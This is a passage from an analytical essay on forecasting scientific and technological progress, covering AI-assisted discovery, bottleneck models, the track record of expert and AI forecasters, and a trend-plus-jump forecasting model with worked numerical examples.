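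Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that a person could analyse the products more carefully. The robots did show that a machine can run a recipe without help, but the dispute is about identifying the product, which also has to be automated well. Speed is also a limit. At 58 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try GNoME's 381,000 candidates, and a hundred would need about three.

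Neither project measures whether AI makes working scientists more productive. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seemed to do so. It described 1,018 scientists at a large company who received an AI tool at different times. With the tool they supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The reported gains shrink from one step to the next, as one would expect with a bottleneck. Economists and journalists cited them widely.

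In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, and asked for the paper to be removed from its public archive. Forecasters should give its figures no weight, even as a rough guess. No other study of that scale has replaced it, so the size of the effect on ordinary laboratories remains largely unmeasured.

### A century of progress in a decade

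Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that trials take time. But he argues that a few discoveries, such as cheap sequencing and gene editing, drive most of the progress, and that talented people could have made many of them much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Millions of expert AI systems might make such discoveries at ten times the usual rate.

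William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by counting research effort. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by a few percent. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which is about 4% a year. At that rate, effort grows about 50-fold in a century. If AI thinking started level with human thinking and grew 25-fold a year, it would reach the same multiple in under 15 months.

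The calculation allows for ideas becoming harder to find, since it requires all the extra effort that a century would have brought. It applies less well to work other than thinking. By the formula above, progress can be ten times faster overall only if AI takes over at least 90% of the work, even if it does its part instantly. Drug discovery accounts for only about a quarter of the cost of a new drug. Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so a drug with a strong effect needs fewer patients and less time. The covid-19 vaccines support this, since they went from a published virus sequence to emergency use in eleven months, although public money and the fast spread of the disease also shortened their trials.

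The CRISPR example has another difficulty. If researchers have overlooked a stock of good discoveries, AI could make them quickly, but that would be a level jump, and progress would slow again once the stock ran out. Amodei's forecast covers a decade, so a large enough stock would satisfy it. A forecast for 2050 would also depend on how fast the stock refills.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will arrive more slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from adopting it, which happens only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that the number of papers has grown exponentially while most measures of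 progress have stayed flat or fallen. Tools that produce more papers could then make matters worse, because the good ones would be harder to find.

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the first argument. Lean checked the proofs at once, and specialists built on the matrix result within weeks, without having to redesign a factory. Laboratories fall between mathematics and factories. NHGRI's laboratories switched to the new sequencing machines within about three years of their launch. That is fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but those laboratories had a simple product and a funder pushing for lower costs. The 722 manuscripts fit the second argument rather well, although readers of a computer-checked proof at least don't have to look for errors.

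Economists have put the idea of bottlenecks into a model. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), treat production as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. When machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the ones that stay expensive, and those end up setting the growth rate. The result turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. For an elasticity e other than 1,

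speed-up of the whole = ((1 − s) + s × k^((e − 1)/e))^(e/(e − 1))

When e is 0.5, this is the same as the formula for a project with one fast step. The table assumes a 60% share for thinking and 40% for experiments.

| Elasticity | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 16 | No limit |

Much of the disagreement is over which row of this table applies. Tadepalli's model of AI research, in which labour and computing power can each make up for a shortage of the other, has an elasticity of 1. A forecaster who assumes the same value for biology will get results like Amodei's, while one who assumes 0.5 will get less than a tripling, however good the AI becomes. Nobody has measured the elasticity for most sciences, and it probably differs a lot between proving theorems and testing drugs.

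The main reply to the economists is that the share need not stay at 60%. Aghion, Jones and Jones agree that growth could become explosive if machines took over every task, including the production of new ideas. Robots that run experiments would raise the share, as would simulations good enough to replace some experiments. The A-Lab is an early attempt to use robots this way. Whether its successors can make a compound and correctly identify it without a chemist is more relevant to how far the share can rise than the number of crystals a program predicts.

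## How well forecasters have anticipated jumps

It is too early to score Amodei's forecast of a compressed century, but researchers have checked how many older technology forecasts came true. Since 2022, they have also asked experts, skilled amateurs and AI systems for numerical forecasts of future advances.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did.

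*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters expected advances too late as often as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. The data did not show why, but a plausible reason is that computing had steady trends to extend.

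Carie Mullins, a co-author, had studied the same question in 2012 for the US Defense Department. Quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins also warned against forecasts that lack a date, a metric or a testable event, because nobody can score them. The two studies share an author and may share data, so they are not independent evidence.

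Military forecasts from the 1990s look better still. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked predictions of what armies would have by 2020, including unmanned vehicles, missiles and electronic warfare, and rated their accuracy as quite high. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Kott notes in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme often takes two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Many of the weapons of 2020 had therefore probably begun as research or programmes when the forecasters wrote, whereas a discovery like the 1987 superconductor has no such long development period before it.

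A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* covers all three groups of forecasts and finds that the studies share many limitations. The studies are fair evidence that trends help with timing, but they do not show how often anyone foresaw a jump.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts that include probabilities are a better test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

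| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, although none solved the hardest problem, and in July 2026 several got a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

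The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts thought machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters thought 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

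Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The simple rules therefore did well mostly in ordinary conditions.

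### One year ahead

Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, predicted the state of AI at the end of that year.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
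| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% when many forecasters answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* attributes the miss on Cybench partly to forecasters judging how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

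### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. The panel began with 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A round on science in August and September 2025 drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

One survey question was about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result less than a year after the survey closed. The question is still formally open because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance. Some forecasters may have given a lower probability for that reason.

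Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, used the rule well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives the event only a 2% chance by 2027 but a 40% chance by 2030. The biggest influence on the 2030 figure was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

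The panel also underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of 15 hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points, so some of the jump could be luck.

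A survey question from April 2026 shows more clearly what went wrong. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of expert work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, and the second implies that doublings would then slow to roughly one every three years. Separate medians need not form one consistent forecast, but nothing in the past results pointed to such a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) recounts that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

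### Asking AI about discoveries

AI systems might do better, since they are trained on far more science than any panel has read. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions drawn from CUSP, a set of 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. Each model was scored on the advances that came after its training data ended.

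| Question | Best model | Worst model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will achieve this? | 79% right | 43% right | 25% by guessing |
| Will this happen by a given date? | 53% right | 45% right | 57% by always answering no |
| How would you solve this problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 | – |
| When will this happen? (median error) | 4 months late | 26 months late | – |

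The models were good at recognising a plausible route but poor at everything else. The solutions they proposed were usually workable in theory but seldom resembled what researchers went on to do. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 3.3 out of 10 for that resemblance.

The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its training cutoff, which its training data could have covered, so the questions seem to test something besides foresight. Many of the questions are altered versions of a real finding. In one case, GPT-5.4 rejected a true claim that certain compounds strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening side effects, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely by the deadline. It then accepted a version in which the compounds did not strengthen the painkillers. Distinguishing between such narrow claims is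 very different from judging whether a field is close to a breakthrough.

The forecast dates were late partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the events. CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who gave sensible dates for a hundred plausible advances would look too late on the ones that came early, and CUSP leaves out the rest. A question asked before the outcome is known avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on a computer-use test was 79.6%. Another model passed 83% in May, sooner than all the forecasting models had predicted.

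Extra information helped only a little. The models scored higher when they could search the literature from before the cutoff, but for later advances most of the gap usually remained. Market indicators had similarly failed to predict advances in electronic components. People given the same material as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. However, the people may have partly remembered some of the 100 AI advances in that comparison, and GPT-4o was the oldest of the six models.

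### Why AI does better in forecasting contests

AI systems have done far better on general questions about politics, economics and current events. AFP reported that in September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the same questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025.

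Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes another claim that AI has matched superforecasters. That claim is based on a Forecasting Research Institute test, which compares new models with superforecasters' answers from 2024. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and so has a stake, but the objection is sound. It does not apply to Wilson's comparison, which tested people and machines at the same time. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to match the best human forecasters in one to two years, which was much closer than the 10 to 15 years the statistician Nate Silver expected. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report both predictions in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

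The results differ from CUSP's partly because the systems differ. Contest entrants search the latest news, and 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, whereas CUSP's main results come from older models answering without a search. The questions differ more. Forecasts of an election or a share price can start from polls, past cases or a current value, and predicting no change often works well, but a particular discovery has no such record. A tie with professionals also doesn't show that the systems can anticipate jumps, because both sides could miss the same one.

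### Four ways to miss

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians confirmed the computer-checked proof within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Many of them update their forecasts only occasionally, so their actual expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

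Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress and sometimes underestimate it. Open Philanthropy found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress in Metaculus forecasts about AI. Sorting errors by what a forecaster could have known is more useful than sorting them by direction.

| Kind of miss | Examples | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Trend ignored | Cybench, eight-hour software tasks | Extending the trend before arguing with it |
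| Slope change missed | AI revenue in 2025, Olympiad gold | Frequent updates |
| True surprise | The superconductor of 1987, the date of the Riemann proof | Only a better estimate of the odds |
| Jump that never came | Carbon removal, obsolete radiologists | Checking what has to happen first |

Ignoring a trend is the easiest mistake to prevent. A forecaster can write down the extrapolation first and then give a reason for each departure from it. "This test looks hard" is a poor reason, because the test was just as hard while scores were rising.

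The revenue forecast was too low because it started from an outdated figure, which was avoidable, and because growth sped up. The $4.7 billion starting figure was months old, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Nobody could have predicted that rate from the earlier trend, but a forecaster who updated the figure every quarter would have caught much of the increase. The same is true of the 2022 tournament, whose participants could not have foreseen the acceleration that reasoning models brought two years later.

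No method would have predicted the date of the Riemann proof, but forecasters could have given better odds. Shortly before the announcement, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the crowd's slow forecast gave a 50% chance of a proof by 2035. If the chance is constant over time, that is a little under 1% for any 40 days, more than 15 times Claude's estimate. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

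Forecasters who predict jumps that never come have often overlooked a slow step. Unless carbon removal had shrunk since 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast implied at least 32-fold growth in two years. Plants take time to build, so counting those under construction would have ruled out most of that growth. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September 2026 had failed. These included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete and OpenAI head Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its failure rate is not typical, but it is a reason to rely less on company heads than Mayland did on Hassabis.

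A surprise can also make forecasters overcorrect. In about a week after the Riemann proof, the odds on a betting market that P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

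## Combining a trend with the chance of a jump

Some forecasters ignore the possibility of a jump, and others overreact to the last one. One model can guard against both errors. It keeps the steady trend as the main forecast and adds a small yearly chance of a large step:

log of the metric this year = log last year + μ + shock + jump

The drift μ and the ordinary shocks work as they do in the random walk for product costs. The jump is zero in most years, but each year it has a chance λ of adding the logarithm of a large factor, such as ten.

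Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, modelled share prices as a trend with a chance of jumps. The standard formula for options, contracts whose value depends on a share's future price, assumed that prices never jump. Merton showed that traders who sold options and hedged them by that formula would earn slightly more than expected most of the time but lose heavily when a price jumped. *Strategic Technology Adoption under Technological Uncertainty* applies the same idea to technology. It assumes that jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, so a forecaster needs only the frequency and average size of the jumps to describe them.

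### Setting the numbers

The forecaster picks the metric on which the decision depends, removes any jumps from its past data, and estimates drift and volatility from what remains. Suppose a metric has a drift of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 over 20 years, apart from one tenfold jump. With the jump left in, the estimated drift is 0.22 and the volatility 0.54, so the forecast would include part of that single jump in every future year.

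The removed jump belongs in the estimate of λ. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere put the chance of a large robust jump at about 0.1% a year for technologies in general and about 1% a year for those that jump at some point. The second figure comes from an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. A simple formula roughly reproduces both figures:

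λ = (jumps on record + 0.1) ÷ (years on record + 100)

With no record, the estimated chance of a jump is 0.1%. Twenty years without a jump lower it only to 0.08%, while one jump in those 20 years raises it to 0.9%.

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. At a drift of 0.10, a tenfold gain is 23 years of progress, which AI Impacts would call moderate. Its rate of 0.1% a year counts only jumps of a century or more, which at this drift means at least a 22,000-fold gain, so tenfold jumps should be more common. Scaling the rate up from the ten large robust events to all 15 robust ones gives 0.15%, and scaling it to all 63 events gives about 0.6%. Reasonable outer limits for the example below are therefore 0.1% and 1%.

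### A worked example

A hypothetical metric has 20 years of data, with a drift of 0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15, both in natural logarithms. The trend alone predicts a 2.7-fold gain over the next ten years, with a typical error of 0.58 in logarithms if shocks are independent. A tenfold gain is 1.3 above that forecast, or 2.24 typical errors, and the chance of a gain at least that large is 1.2% under a normal distribution.

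Now add a 1% yearly chance of a tenfold jump. Over ten years, the chance of no jump is 90.5%, of exactly one 9.0% and of more than one 0.5%. After one jump, the metric ends at least tenfold higher unless ordinary progress over the whole decade is negative, so the chance of a tenfold gain is 96%. The total is

0.905 × 1.2% + 0.090 × 96% + 0.5% ≈ 10%

| Result after ten years | No jumps | 0.1% chance a year | 1% chance a year |
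|---|---|---|---|
| Median gain | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Chance of at least doubling | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Chance of a tenfold gain | 1.2% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Chance of a hundredfold gain | under one in a billion | 0.02% | 0.6% |

A buyer who only needs the metric to double can ignore jumps, but they matter a great deal to someone considering a safeguard against a tenfold gain. If the safeguard costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth buying when the chance of that gain is above 5%. The chance is below 5% in the second column and well above it in the third, so the safeguard is worth buying only under the third column's estimate.

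Raising the volatility is a poor substitute for the jump term. A volatility of 0.27 would also give a 10% chance of a tenfold gain, but it would raise the chance that the metric ends the decade lower than it started from 4% under the original trend to about 16%.

Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks raises the three chances of a tenfold gain to 4.7%, 5.6% and 13%. Using the corrected formula therefore changes the forecast more than adding a 0.1% jump rate does. If the logarithm of jump size follows an exponential distribution with the same average, the 10% chance of a tenfold gain falls to 7%, because many jumps are smaller than tenfold. But the chance of a hundredfold gain rises from 0.6% to 2%.

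### Rivals that are already visible

The jump term is for surprises, so a known rival technology can have its own trend instead. Farmer and Lafond calculate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another from the expected gap between the logarithms of their costs, divided by a combined typical error (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors). In their example, a hypothetical competitor to solar panels costs a third as much in 2013 and on average does not get cheaper. If its cost is as volatile as that of solar panels, their formula gives solar an 18% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and 71% after 20.

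When a rival technology overtakes the leading one, the frontier usually changes slope without jumping in level. A jump does occur if the rival must first pass a threshold, such as the range that aircraft needed to cross the Atlantic. Extrapolating the rival's progress to that threshold then gives the date of the jump.

### Updating after a jump

Once other laboratories have reproduced the result, the forecaster should move the starting point immediately, because gains are permanent in a random walk. Whether to change the slope is harder to decide, because growth after past jumps has varied widely. In Grace's account, the record for the intensity of artificial light rose by about 0.5% a year until around 1943, when flashes in argon gas far exceeded it. The record then rose by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. After the Pyramid of Djoser, four more record pyramids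 raised the greatest height from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

In 14 of the 20 AI Impacts trends with jumps, a sharp change of slope coincided with a jump. That 70% is too high a starting estimate of the chance that any one jump comes with a sharp change of slope, because those trends contained 88 jumps, and as few as 16% of them may have come with one. One in three, which lies between the two figures, is a defensible starting estimate.

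Evidence then has to accumulate. If the old drift was 0.10 and later growth matches a new drift exactly, the number of years needed to go from one in three to 95% confidence is about

7.3 × K² ÷ (change in drift)²

With a volatility K of 0.15, detecting a change in drift takes four years if the drift has tripled to 0.30, 16 years if it has doubled and 65 years if it has risen by half. A modest change can therefore go undetected for longer than the period most forecasts cover. Correlated shocks would make detection take even longer.

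Until there is enough evidence to tell which history is under way, the forecaster should keep both possibilities. If the new drift might be 0.30, the ten-year forecast is a two-in-three chance of growth around 2.7-fold and a one-in-three chance of growth around 20-fold. The weighted average of the two on a log scale is 5.3-fold, which is not the central forecast of either history. The size of the jump is little help in telling the histories apart. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's component data, the size of an initial gain was only weakly correlated with the share of improvement that came in the next two years, and the correlation of −0.15 could easily be chance.

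The chance of another jump rises as well. The clustering that Yin and Wang found supports this for records of any size, and by the formula for λ, a first jump raises the rate about tenfold. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* applies a similar idea to a company's decision about when to buy. In its model, new technologies arrive at one rate right after a jump, and the rate changes if none arrives within a set period. Timing matters most when a purchase is hard to undo, the case that Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) analysed in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*. A company has a reason to wait if it expects another improvement soon, and to buy now if it expects a long plateau.

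### Which model suits which field

| Type of field | Example | Suitable model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering with many parts | Battery packs | Drift and volatility, with a jump rate near zero | Gains in separate parts average out, and no part makes up most of the total |
| Search for one substance | Superconductors | Little drift, with waits and step sizes borrowed from similar searches | A single compound can set the record |
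| Problems with quick checks | Mathematical proofs | A high jump rate that rises with each new AI model, up to a ceiling | Computers confirm a result at once, but people can solve each problem only once |
| Slow experiments | New drugs | Drift, with a possible change of slope after a delay | Trials limit the pace even if discovery leaps |

Grace found another sign that a field's forecast needs a jump term. Ten of the AI Impacts trends looked like a straight line at some times and like exponential growth at others, and all ten contained jumps. The 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to contain jumps.

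### When one advance reaches several fields

Merton assumed that important news usually concerns one company or its industry, so different shares rarely jump at the same time. AI weakens the equivalent assumption for science, because a single model can work on many subjects. The October 2026 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems came from one unreleased OpenAI model, and a forecaster who had treated those problems as independent would have thought so many solutions in one day almost impossible.

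The table covers five fields over ten years. Each field has a 1% yearly chance of a jump, or 9.5% over the decade. The rows differ in how much of that chance comes from a shared cause that makes all five jump together.

| Share of the jump rate from a common cause | At least one field jumps | Three or more fields jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.7% |
| Half | 26% | 5% |
| All | 9.5% | 9.5% |

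A funder who backs five fields in the hope of one breakthrough is less likely to get it when jumps are correlated. For a government that fears several upheavals at once, the risk is about seven times as high in the second row as in the first. Nobody has measured the right share, so it makes sense to calculate both extremes and see whether the decision changes.

Attributing jumps in different fields to a common cause also requires a plausible mechanism. The SS Great Eastern was a jump in ship size, and it laid the transatlantic cable of 1866, which was another jump. Grace considered whether one had caused the other and thought it unlikely, since other ships had laid the first cable. The mechanism is clearer for AI, but its effects would reach different fields at different times. A model that proves theorems in a day might also find better drug candidates, which would then spend years in trials.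 A jump in a field where results can be checked quickly is therefore a reason to raise the estimated jump rate, or the chance of a later change of slope, in slower fields that use the same tools.

### Is the jump rate just a guess?

The answer depends on the jump rate, which nobody knows. In the worked example, the ten-year chance of a tenfold gain varies with that rate as follows.

| Yearly jump rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a tenfold gain |
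|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | AI Impacts, all years pooled | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | AI Impacts average, and Sempere's estimate for all technologies | 2.2% |
| 0.2% | AI Impacts trends with at least one large robust jump | 3.1% |
| 1% | Sempere's technologies that jumped | 10% |
| 2% | Sempere's guess for AI, if it is a technology that jumps | 18% |

Sempere gave a 30% chance that AI is such a technology, which brings the last figure down to about 6%. Sempere also warned that historical rates might apply only while people do the research. If AI multiplied the number of attempts by ten, the jump rate could rise as much as tenfold, though probably less, because Yin and Wang found that records grow more slowly than attempts.

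The range is wide, but each extra 0.1% in the yearly rate adds a little under one percentage point to the ten-year chance, so the buyer of the safeguard can work backwards from a chance to a rate. A 5% chance corresponds to a jump rate of about 0.4% a year. The buyer then has to judge only whether the true rate is above or below that, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

An AI Impacts researcher replied to Sempere that the group had already investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausibly big jumps, and had found large robust jumps in three. Seven is a small sample, but the result is consistent with Sempere's guess that about a third of such technologies would meet the stricter test.

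Step And Wait is a more systematic approach, because it is fitted to many technologies at once and can forecast one that has no record. Sood and colleagues found that technologies in the same market behaved alike. In monitors, the typical step was 46% to 82% and came every three to five years. In data transfer, it was 6-fold to 12-fold and came every two to five years. A tenfold step would be ordinary for a new kind of data link but very surprising for a new kind of monitor, so the choice of comparable technologies matters more than the exact statistics. The model assumes no progress between steps, but Sood and colleagues suggest allowing slow growth during the waits, as the combined model does. Pooling data across technologies can't settle the rate of very rare jumps, because even a database of 25 technologies contains few of them.

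### Keeping score

Forecasters can check the trend every year by testing whether new readings fall within the predicted range about as often as they should. They can check the jump rate only over many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether a 2% forecast was accurate. Among fifty independent forecasts of a tenfold gain, about one should come true if the chance is 2%, and about five if it is 10%. If the fields share causes, the successes will bunch together, and fifty forecasts will provide less evidence.

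Grouping forecasts by probability, as M'Hamdi and Jeong did, shows overconfidence that a list of hits and misses would hide. Forecasters should also compare their results with a simpler forecast, such as the trend with no jump term, and record at the start why they chose the jump rate. If a forecast later misses, they can then tell whether the rate, the size of the jump or the choice of comparable fields was wrong.
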